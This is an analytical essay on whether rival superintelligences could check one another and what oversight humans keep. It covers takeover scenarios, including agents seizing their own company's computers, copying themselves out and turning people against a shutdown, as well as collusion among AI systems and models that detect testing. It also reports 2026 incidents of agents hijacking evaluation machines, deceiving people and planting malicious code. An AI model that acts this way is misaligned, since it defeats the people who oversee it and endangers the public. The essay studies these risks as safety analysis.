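# Whether Superintelligences Could Check One Another, and What Oversight Humans Would Keep

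## The argument that only a superintelligence could restrain another

One of the oldest questions in AI safety is what could restrain an AI system far more capable than the people around it. One answer is another system of the same kind. People who give this answer usually reason that humans would be too slow and too easily fooled to restrain such a system on their own, but that several systems of similar strength could restrain one another. Rival states and separate branches of government limit one another in a similar way. Whether this would work for AI systems depends on several claims that are easy to mistake for a single one.

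### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, from negotiating to programming. A chess program that beats the world champion is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. It might last days or years. The Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) gives an extreme example of a fast, or "hard", takeoff that starts well below human level. On 1 January a toy AI is about as smart as a cow, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and started to build a ring around the sun. The speed of takeoff determines how much a lead matters. If a developer is two months ahead, its rivals stay close behind throughout a ten-year takeoff, but in a three-week takeoff it would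 reach superintelligence before they had even begun.

An outcome is unipolar if one AI system, or one group with one goal, ends up with decisive power. A single laboratory's system, for example, might become so good at hacking and weapons design that all the world's armies together could not stop it. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition combined. The outcome would be multipolar if, for example, systems in several countries had comparable power and none could overrule the others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom (2016) uses a related term, singleton, for a world with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. Many parties could form a singleton by treaty, and so could several superintelligences that settled all their disputes by agreement, so a world might begin multipolar and still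 end up acting as one.

A system is aligned if it has the goals that the people it affects have or would endorse, and misaligned otherwise. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) imagines a corporation called Omniscience whose AI talks with every customer all day and learns from these conversations who influences whom across a whole society. The chief executive cannot understand what the AI has learned, so he tells it to maximise profits. Most people given that order would weigh it against norms such as "do not steal", but Hibbard's AI would break the norm whenever it found a way around the legal penalty. It is misaligned even though it does exactly what the executive said. Sharing its owner's goals would not make a system aligned either, since one that faithfully served a dictator would satisfy only its designer. Bostrom therefore separates the control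 problem of how to make AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of how to get the people with that power to use it for the common good.

Human oversight is the ability of people to learn what an AI system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it. Hibbard gives a self-driving car as an example of oversight that works. The car may calculate that it is 9.31 metres from a stop sign, a figure the passenger may not know, but the passenger understands streets and the reason for the trip well enough to take the wheel. The head of Omniscience can still give orders, but he has lost most of his oversight because he can no longer judge what those orders will do.

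### Four ways to check an agent

Restraining another agent can mean detecting, deterring, blocking, or reversing its actions, and an agent that can do one of these may be unable to do the others.

Suppose a company's finance director invents sales and uses them to take money from the company. An outside auditor can detect the fraud by phoning some of the supposed customers, but she doesn't control the company's bank account, so the money can leave while she is still writing her report. The bank can block the theft by refusing any large transfer that lacks a second signature, even if it can't tell which transfers are honest. The director is deterred if he expects to lose more than he would gain, which requires a penalty as well as a good chance of discovery. Even the best auditor won't deter him if he is ready to flee to a country with no extradition treaty. A court may later reverse the theft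 by ordering him to repay the money, if he still has it. But if he also cancelled safety inspections to hide the hole in the accounts, and a worker died as a result, no court can reverse the death.

The differences between detecting, blocking, deterring and reversing a harmful act grow with the power of the agents. One superintelligence might detect that another was about to seize a country's electricity grid but be unable to stop it. It might deter the attempt by threatening retaliation, but the retaliation might mostly harm people. Detection helps human oversight only if the superintelligence tells people what it found, truthfully and in terms they can follow. Some harms are permanent, so an arrangement that relied on reversing harm would fail in the cases that matter most.

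### The five premises

These distinctions make it possible to state the argument in a testable form. An active superintelligence here means one that is running and able to affect the world.

1. Humans alone could not restrain an active superintelligence.
2. A system of comparable ability could.
3. Several such systems would exist.
4. They would have reason to restrain one another.
5. Their restraint would serve humans.

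The word "only" in the argument depends on the first premise. If people could detect a dangerous plan and cut the power in time, a second superintelligence would be unnecessary, and it would bring dangers of its own. Some writers think people could lose even to AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes AI systems of merely human ability that come to outnumber people and command more resources, which gives them the advantage if they coordinate.

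The second premise is not necessarily true, because two equally capable agents may each be able to destroy what the other is trying to protect. Bostrom gives the example of a future biotechnology in which a microbe that wrecks the natural environment is cheap to make and protection against it is prohibitively expensive. A guardian superintelligence in that world might detect a rival's preparations and might deter the rival with threats, but it could not block the release. If a superintelligence of comparable ability cannot block another's actions, and its threats also fail, then nothing restrains an active superintelligence. The only remaining safeguards are to align the system before activating it or to leave it switched off.

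Without several systems of similar strength, the outcome is unipolar, and people depend on the goals of whichever system came first. Some proposals aim for a unipolar outcome. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, sort the known ideas for making all AI on Earth safe according to how many superintelligences they involve. In one family of ideas, the first superintelligence prevents the creation of any others. In another, many AIs form a net that polices any rogue among them. The first family makes the third premise false, so nobody can fully pursue both approaches.

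The fourth premise is about motive. Several superintelligences might ignore one another, divide the world between them, or collude, meaning cooperate against the interests or instructions of the people they are meant to serve. In any of these cases, having several of them would protect nobody. The premise could also fail if the systems are copies or near-copies of one design because, as Bostrom points out, they may all contain the same control flaw, including the system meant to restrain the others.

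Even a lasting balance among superintelligences could leave people out, and then the fifth premise fails. Bostrom draws an analogy to competition among modern humans, which did little for the long-term prospects of the other hominid species that once lived beside them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a related worry. As the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes his views, a handful of superintelligences would control everything, from robot armies to the information people see. Having several of them would not return any of that control to people. The outcome would depend on whose values they hold, and he wants democratic processes to decide that.

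The reassuring conclusion that superintelligences would keep people safe from one another requires the second, third, fourth and fifth premises all to be true. Someone who put each at 80 per cent, given the ones before it, would put all four together at about 41 per cent. These figures are invented to show how quickly confidence falls when an argument depends on several premises. Even if the argument fails, people might be safe for some other reason, such as the first system being aligned. Someone who accepts the first premise but rejects any of the others has a reason to delay the first superintelligence and no reason to want a second one as a safeguard.

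### How the idea developed

The pessimistic half of the argument is much older than the hopeful half. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He imagined many machines talking to one another, but they would sharpen one another's wits, which makes the human position worse. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and "we would survive at their sufferance".

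Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI for decades, recalls in AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that Minsky also urged him, around 1990, to publish an early version of the hopeful half of this argument. Drexler's idea was to get trustworthy answers from several untrustworthy AI systems by setting up checks and balances among them. The account is Drexler's own memory of a conversation thirty-five years earlier, and he regrets that he was slow to publish.

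The hope reached a wide public in December 2015, when OpenAI was founded as a non-profit research company. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. The copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* reads "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely". The statement does not mention AIs restraining one another. That argument came in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex quotes at length. Levy asked the company's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether free access to powerful AI would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that humanity restrains its bad members because most humans are good and collectively stronger, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. He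 saw more danger in a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

Altman's analogy assumes the third, fourth and fifth premises all at once. It also assumes that good people stay in charge of their AIs, so that most AIs are good because most people are.

Slate Star Codex's reply, six days after OpenAI's founding, disputed both assumptions. It argued that a hard takeoff would leave little time between the first useful AI and the point where nobody "has" the AIs, so giving everyone their own would achieve nothing. It also argued that asking whether a good or bad person will "use" a superintelligence presupposes that somebody can control it, which is in doubt. The post instead imagined a Dr. Good, who tests his system for as long as safety requires, and a Dr. Amoral, who does not. If Dr. Good publishes his methods, Dr. Amoral downloads them and finishes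 first. OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, accepted much of this. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, he granted that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal.

Hibbard disagreed with this argument in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He thought a fast takeoff unlikely because gaining knowledge requires interacting with the world, which takes time. For the same reason, a secret project would be hard to hide, because it would use a lot of resources and leave traces that AI would be good at spotting. Governments could then step in to block it. This is a more modest hope than Altman's, and it requires the first premise to be false, at least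 for early systems. Hibbard did not count on competition to keep people safe. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that competing AI systems might endanger humans and that safety constraints on them might be hard to enforce.

Bostrom's paper of the following year states the hopeful argument more carefully than its supporters had. In a close race, the argument goes, no system gets far ahead, and if the controls on one fail, there are other AIs, "presumably under human control, to hem it in". Bostrom found this "quite problematic" as a case for openness, and its first weakness is the assumption that humans would control the other AIs. A more recent form of the argument relies less on open access and more on engineering. Drexler, who returned to the subject in 2025, argues that designers can prevent collusion by how they arrange many different systems, with people choosing among the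 plans the systems propose.

AI has advanced a great deal since 2015, and in late 2026 the strongest systems do expert-level work on many problems in mathematics and programming and can carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. But their abilities are uneven, and none greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, so experiments on them provide only indirect evidence about the five premises. Slate Star Codex argued when AI was far weaker that a system that passes every test at a low level of ability may not stay stable as its ability grows, because greater ability brings more ways to cause trouble. A present-day system may also behave well towards people, or report another system's misconduct, partly because it could not get away with anything else, and a superintelligence might be under no such pressure. Bad results carry over somewhat better than good ones.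 If today's systems cover for one another in an experiment, the fourth premise can fail even without superintelligence, but a clean record would leave open what much stronger systems would do.

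## Whether humans could restrain an active superintelligence without one of their own

The first premise of the argument is that humans alone could not restrain an active superintelligence. People who accept it often start from the fact that AI does not stop improving at human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the game of Go, where AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. The essay sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to wipe out humanity.

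Go is a poor model in one respect, though, because even a Go program that never loses can't stop someone from unplugging it. Anyone who claims that people couldn't restrain a superintelligence has to explain what would stop them from shutting it off.

### The advantages of greater ability

The simplest advantage a superintelligence would have over its human overseers is speed. Suppose it thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, and its overseers go home for sixteen hours. By the time they return, it has done 1,600 hours of thinking, as much as one person does in forty working weeks. The factor of a hundred is invented, but even a factor of ten would give it four weeks.

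A developer can also run many copies of a system at once. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, said the world could have billions of AI systems in four years if progress since 2018 is any guide. These systems would outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Copies make a system harder to stop once it has spread, because people have to find all of them. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, described a similar imbalance in cyberattacks, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once, during a panel discussion in Las Vegas reported by Egan (2026) in *Godfather of AI*.

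Hacking and persuasion would help a system get past technical safeguards and the people who control them. Incidents in 2026 provide some evidence of both. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. In August, as Egan reports, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code, without anyone prompting it to do either. But these systems were not trying to take over the world, and Christiano describes the harm from such incidents so far as "very small-scale".

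People may also fail to understand what a system is doing until it is too late to object. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so they will need AI to review other AI. An engineer might then approve a change to one model on another's recommendation, without being able to tell whether either was right. Tests are of limited help. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano told an audience that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want.

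The main reason to doubt that these advantages would be decisive is Hibbard's point that learning about the world takes time. Thinking faster does not shorten a month-long experiment. Christiano disputes how much protection this gives. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of controlling it, partly because it would learn well from real experience once it had some. Nobody has tested this, and it may be the most important factual disagreement about the first premise.

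### Christiano's estimate and the trouble with "just shut it down"

Christiano set out his case in three Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In the Christiano and Wiblin transcript, he defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots" on Earth as humans do today. He says anyone trying to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover by this definition doesn't require anyone to die, but he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would.

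He thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to take the very fastest path, but he thinks it would still be exceptionally high with realistic policy responses. He also says there is no quantitative model behind any such number and no class of similar past events to consult.

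His estimates have changed quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which took the figures from Gizmodo. By mid-November he was telling Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

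Christiano had changed his mind because of how well AI was doing at research in mathematics and computer science, and because of a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and found its AI improving twice as fast as the year before, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't check all of the evidence. Christiano's estimate more than doubled in about two months, so it was probably never very firm, and he doesn't claim that it was.

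Other well-informed people expect slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil discussed a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that one would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. These forecasts are only about timing, so someone could agree with Erdil about the date and with Christiano about what would happen afterwards.

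*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the path to takeover that Christiano fears. A group of AI agents inside a company gains control of the company's computers and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over internet-dependent infrastructure and finally overthrow the government. The obvious reply is that somebody would shut the system down long before then.

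Christiano gives several reasons why that might not happen. People would have to agree that a shutdown was necessary, and a capable system could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against one another. For example, a government might order power companies to cut off the large data centres. On the same day, millions of people might see convincing evidence that the order is part of a coup, spread partly by people who believe it. The manager of a power station would then have to decide whether to obey. Christiano said in his second lecture that it would be unclear to ordinary people whether AI was causing the problem or a government or technology company was abusing AI.

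Shutting AI down would also be expensive, and more so if rivals kept theirs running. It might not work if someone had already stolen the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the thief could run the model on other computers. Switching off the original would then remove only the careful owner's copy. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says it seems impossible to protect a model's weights from a determined state when the model runs across the major cloud services. For these reasons Christiano thinks developers should slow down now, while they build the means to slow down later. He fears that AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which would leave little time to build those means.

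thezvi describes a key disagreement over whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face would grow into a takeover if the agents were much stronger, and lists some better outcomes. The system might get the high score it sought and want nothing more, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it. All of these are possible, but humans restrain the system only in the last one, since in the others their safety depends on what the system happens to want.

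### Control of chips, power and factories

Most of Christiano's reasons concern human disagreement and delay. They don't change the fact that a program stops when its chips lose power, however intelligent it is. People can block a system this way without understanding its plans or matching its intelligence.

Restraining a superintelligence would require humans to know where it is running. Some governments already restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states also track shipments, keep inventories and use chips that report their location. But a list of chips would not show what each chip was doing. An inspector who saw a data centre drawing its usual amount of power could not tell whether it was answering customers' questions or training a more dangerous model.

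80,000 Hours describes one attempt to solve that problem, a pilot by Amodo Design, a British hardware laboratory. The operator of a data centre declares which model it is running. A separate machine repeats the centre's computations with that model and checks whether the results account for all the traffic on the network. Unexplained traffic suggests that the centre is doing something undeclared. The method doesn't require anyone to understand how the model thinks, but the checking machine must be secure against tampering, which gets harder to guarantee as the inspected system gets better at hacking.

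Amodo's chief executive, Tom Milton, estimates that only about fifty engineers in the world work on verifying how people use AI chips. He says that if the United States and China agreed next month to pause the training of new models, the only way to check compliance would be to shut data centres down entirely. That would also stop all the useful work the chips do, and governments would find it hard to accept. The physical power to stop AI therefore already exists in a crude form, but without better tools, governments may not be willing to use it in time.

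Human physical control over a superintelligence also weakens as machines take over physical work. A system with no robots needs people to repair power lines, deliver fuel and make replacement chips, and those people could refuse. The system could still pay them, deceive them or persuade them that it was on their side. If robots did all this work under the system's control, refusing to work would no longer restrain it. BetaKit notes that Christiano counts the seizure of robots and other infrastructure among the risks. Keeping people in charge of chip factories and power stations would therefore protect them for longer than an emergency switch on a data centre that AI runs and maintains.

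### Defences built in advance

Some defences work against an attacker more intelligent than the people who built them. Encryption is the best example. If a message can only be read by solving a mathematical problem that really is too hard for any computer, greater intelligence does not help an attacker read it.

It is difficult to know that the problem really is too hard. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that US security agencies issued a joint statement in late 2026 on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and several large companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. It was still unclear exactly what had happened. But a warning like this shows the weakness of defences built in advance, which cover only the attacks that somebody thought of and take a long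 time to replace across millions of machines.

Drexler, the engineer who proposed checks and balances among AI systems, thinks limited AI could do much to build a defensively stable world before stronger systems arrive. Limited AI carries out bounded tasks and has no wider aims. In a defensively stable world, attacks would rarely succeed and so would rarely be worth trying. For example, a limited system might rewrite a hospital's software and supply a mathematical proof that certain kinds of break-in no longer work. A short, simple program could check the proof, so the hospital wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

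Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and co-wrote *The Problem*, has a well-known reply to plans of this kind. He thinks an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one soon afterwards.

This reply is persuasive against any plan to secure the world with one decisive act. It is less persuasive against Drexler's plan, because thousands of small improvements to software, disease monitoring and power grids could add up without any single system being very powerful. But Yudkowsky is right that making a hospital safer does nothing to stop a laboratory from training a superintelligence. Drexler's plan also needs time. People might rebuild a great deal if they had ten years between the first useful limited systems and the first superintelligence, but if Christiano is right that the whole transition could take months, most of the old software would still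 be running when it ended.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Another proposal is for governments to stop one another from getting that far. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each refrained from a nuclear attack partly because the other could destroy it in return, an arrangement known as mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues believe something similar already holds for AI, and call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. The expectation of sabotage should deter each state from making such a bid.

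Rivals would have reason to carry out the threat, because a state that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger everyone, and a state that kept control could dominate the others. The fear of domination has some precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

MAIM might well prevent a superintelligence if the sabotage comes early enough, but it gives people no way to restrain one that is already active. It works by threatening a government that can change its plans and a project housed in buildings that missiles and hackers can reach. Once the government has lost control of the system, it can no longer comply, and bombing the data centre doesn't remove copies running elsewhere. If the government has kept control, its new system might defeat the retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues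 themselves mention a missile defence good enough to leave a rival unable to strike back.

It is hard to know when to act. A nuclear explosion is impossible to miss, but a training run that is about to produce superintelligence may look much like any other. METR needed eleven weeks of access to measure the pace of progress at a single cooperative company, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information. A government that waited too long would find its threat useless, while one that acted too early might attack an ordinary commercial project. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists defining thresholds for escalation among the problems with no neat technical solution.

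The penalty is also milder than in the nuclear case. A state that starts a nuclear war may cease to exist, while a state that loses a data centre can build another and restore its research from copies, so its leaders might decide to take the risk. A harsher penalty would be more frightening but could start a war between nuclear powers. To reduce that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, making them more transparent to rivals, and telling rivals clearly which steps would follow which provocations. These measures are sensible, but a state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide its best chips. MAIM would probably delay large, visible projects, but it would do little about a small or secret one.

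### What a comparable system would add

The second premise is that a system of comparable ability could do what humans can't. It would lack some human handicaps. It could work without rest at the same speed as its rival and run as many copies, if it had as many chips. It could also follow technical work that people find unreadable. So it would probably be much better than people at detecting a dangerous plan.

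A guardian might still be unable to block an attack, as in Bostrom's example of the cheap microbe. It would have to protect every power grid and laboratory, while its rival would need to get into only one. The guardian might also arrive too late. If its rival had a month's lead and had already spread to computers around the world, being equally intelligent wouldn't let the guardian recall those copies. The second premise is therefore more plausible if the guardian is already in place when the danger appears and people have already built good defences for it to use, though those defences would then provide some of the protection.

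### What people could keep as the gap grows

How well people could restrain a system on their own depends on how far ahead of them it is. At a modest gap, the system beats the best experts in many fields but falls short of superintelligence, and a team of experts can still work out what it did within a few days. At a large gap, the system is a superintelligence but still depends on chips, power and repairs that people control. At an extreme gap, it no longer needs people for any of these, or it has techniques that nobody else understands. The table gives a rough judgement for a system that resists, since a corrigible system, meaning one willing to let people correct it, would be easier to stop at any level.

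| | Modest gap | Large gap | Extreme gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Most serious misconduct, though some only afterwards | Physical activity and unusual use of chips, but few hidden plans | Little until the effects are obvious |
| Deter | Often, if the system expects people to catch it and has something to lose | Mainly the companies and governments that might build or release it | Almost nothing |
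| Block | Usually, by removing its access or its power | Only while people know where every copy is and agree to act | Only if a defence built earlier happens to hold |
| Reverse | Much of the damage to data and money | Some damage, but not deaths or the escape of copies | Almost nothing |

The first premise is probably false at a modest gap and probably true at an extreme one. At a large gap it could be true or false, depending more on what people had done beforehand than on their intelligence. If they had kept track of the chips, protected the weights and agreed who could order a shutdown, they might be able to block a superintelligence for a while without the help of another. So far they have done little of this, and a system that resisted would try to widen a large gap into an extreme one.

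## Whether there would be several superintelligences of comparable strength

The third premise is that several superintelligences would exist and be close enough in strength to restrain one another. Two superintelligences would not satisfy it if one could disable the other within hours, because people would then be no better off than if the stronger one were alone.

### Why the first system might have no equals

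Bostrom made the best-known case for a single winner in his book *Superintelligence*, which KatjaGrace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7*. A decisive strategic advantage depends on how far a system is ahead of its rivals, so even a very capable system lacks one if another is almost as capable. In past technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead, which would be more than enough for a decisive advantage if takeoff lasted only weeks.

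Bostrom thinks one system could also get far ahead in a slower takeoff, if progress speeds up along the way. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, two projects each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Each project takes nine months to reach the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader becomes superintelligent in month twelve, while its rival reaches the earlier point in month fifteen and superintelligence in month eighteen. Although their takeoffs overlap, the leader has six months in which nothing can match it.

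A leader might choose not to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such a lead. A government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, but an AI that cared enough about the prize might accept it.

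### What a leader gains and risks by attacking

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one system or several would survive, which they call the "polarity problem". Their model assumes that each system seeks power and can plan strategically. Its three main quantities are how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, how long its rival needs to build a defence, and how far the rival lags behind the leader.

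Both systems first go through takeoff, which the model assumes takes equally long for each. The leader can strike once its takeoff and its attack time are over. The rival starts later by the length of the lag, and it is safe once its own takeoff and its defence time are over. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so only one system survives if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the lag is 122 days and the rival needs 10 days to secure its computers. The leader then has 132 days to attack, so an attack that takes 30 days succeeds and one that takes 200 days fails. If the lag is 14 days, the leader has 24 days and the 30-day attack also fails. The condition favours the attacker, because a rival that can defend itself as fast as the leader can attack still loses if it starts later.

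The leader won't know these durations exactly, so it has to weigh three outcomes. If it attacks and wins, nobody can interfere with its goals. If it attacks and fails, it has wasted resources and may face retaliation or lose valuable trade. If it leaves the rival alone, it can put all its resources into its own projects, but the rival may get in its way or overtake it and attack later. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader values these outcomes at 100, 40 and 50. Attacking is then worthwhile if its chance of winning is better than one in six. If retaliation lowered the value of failure to minus 100, the chance would have to be better than three in four. This illustrates why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want failed attacks to leave the attacker much worse off.

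The rival has less reason to strike first. Its attack succeeds only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time, and it may leave itself open to attack while it prepares. If neither system knows which of them is ahead, both have more reason to defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AI systems uncertain about one another's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want states to make their data centres more transparent to rivals. The two recommendations differ partly because the polarity model rules out bargaining, which makes accurate information about the other side less useful.

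Several conditions would make more than one survivor likely:

- The lag is short, which is more likely when many developers compete and ability grows smoothly.
- Defence is quick compared with attack.
- There are many rivals, since the leader has to defeat all of them. With an 80 per cent chance against each of ten rivals, and independent results, it would beat all ten about 11 per cent of the time.
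- The leader gains more from trade than from conquest and can make a promise of peace that others believe.

It is uncertain whether defence would be quick even against cyberattacks, the kind of conflict the model fits best. If a program has a hundred hidden flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the defender has repaired a different flaw from the one the attacker found. If both find all hundred, the defender can repair them all, leaving the attacker nothing to exploit. More effort on both sides can therefore shift the advantage from attack to defence, but a superintelligence that has just appeared may face software that nobody has examined so thoroughly.

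Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world in which several systems survive would probably be safer, partly because some of them might be aligned. But they admit that encouraging more AI projects could make people less safe overall, because it would be harder to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system.

### How a small lead can become a large one

The model's result that the length of takeoff doesn't matter seems to contradict Bostrom. That result depends on the assumption that attack and defence times are fixed, but a leader much more capable than its rival could probably attack faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff may matter if success depends on the two sides' relative capabilities.

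If capability doubles every D days and a rival follows the same path L days behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the rival. The table compares a lag of about four months with one of two weeks.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 122-day lag | Leader's advantage with a 14-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 30 days | 17 times | 1.4 times |
| 14 days | about 400 times | 2 times |

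The rival in the middle column stays exactly 122 days behind, but by the last row that lag equals almost nine doublings instead of one.

These figures are only an illustration. Capability has no agreed unit, and 400 times as much capability may not bring 400 times as much power. A system that designs weapons 400 times as fast still has to wait for factories to build them. But in a race to find the only way into a computer network, being twice as fast might be enough to win everything. The lead may also be temporary, because if progress levels off, the rival reaches the same level 122 days later. The leader would have to turn its advantage into lasting power before then.

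In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's 2014 post, Christiano doubted that a small group could get far enough ahead to outcompete everyone else. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them. A small group with better tools also tends to do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This argument is weaker now that the largest developers spend far more than a billion dollars. By the same estimate, a company with a hundred times the budget would need only a hundredfold increase in productivity.

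The forecaster Kokotajlo replied to this kind of argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). He assumed gradual progress, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could take over the world if it chose to.

He argues that a leader can pull ahead without outproducing everyone else combined. Suppose the leader makes ten discoveries a month and the second-best project makes eight, both keep theirs secret, and the rest of the world publishes a hundred a month. After a year both projects know the 1,200 public discoveries, but the leader has 120 secret ones and its rival has 96. The gap grows by two discoveries a month, or faster if discoveries help produce more discoveries.

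Kokotajlo thinks a great power with a thirty-year lead over everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past three centuries. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months would equal thirty years at the historical pace. The argument is by analogy, and he says he is not a historian. He also mistakenly equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, when at his own speeds it would equal 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least sixty times as fast.

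The argument that one project would keep its lead is weakest where it relies on secrecy. Kokotajlo mentions that England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. He thinks an AI project would be easier to keep secret than a whole economy's technology, and notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build its own bomb. But someone who steals a bomb design still needs a factory and nuclear material, whereas someone who steals model weights needs only enough chips to run them, and so might close a gap of months in a few days.

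### What today's gaps can tell us

In late 2026, several companies offer models of broadly similar ability, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. If takeoff began tomorrow and took ten years, there would probably be several superintelligences by the end.

Today's small gaps between developers are much weaker evidence about a fast takeoff. A developer four months behind now sells a somewhat worse product, but if capability doubled every two weeks, the same delay could leave it unable to compete. Comparisons between products also miss whatever companies have not released. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition and keep their best discoveries to themselves, so public tests would become less informative just when the gap began to matter most.

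Open-weight models let many groups keep competing, but the weights of last year's best model don't give a group the chips to run many copies or to train its successor. A university with a downloaded model is not comparable in power to a company with a hundred thousand times as many chips, even if their models get the same test score.

### How many checks a million copies provide

Even if several developers build superintelligence at about the same time, the number of systems running would overstate the number of independent checks on any one of them. A company might use 10,000 copies of one model to guard a power grid. The copies could watch many more substations than one could, but if one overlooks a certain kind of sabotage, the others probably will too.

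Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this effect in a betting market. Ten agents, all running the same small open-weight model, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.7, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. With N agents and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent forecasters is

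N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

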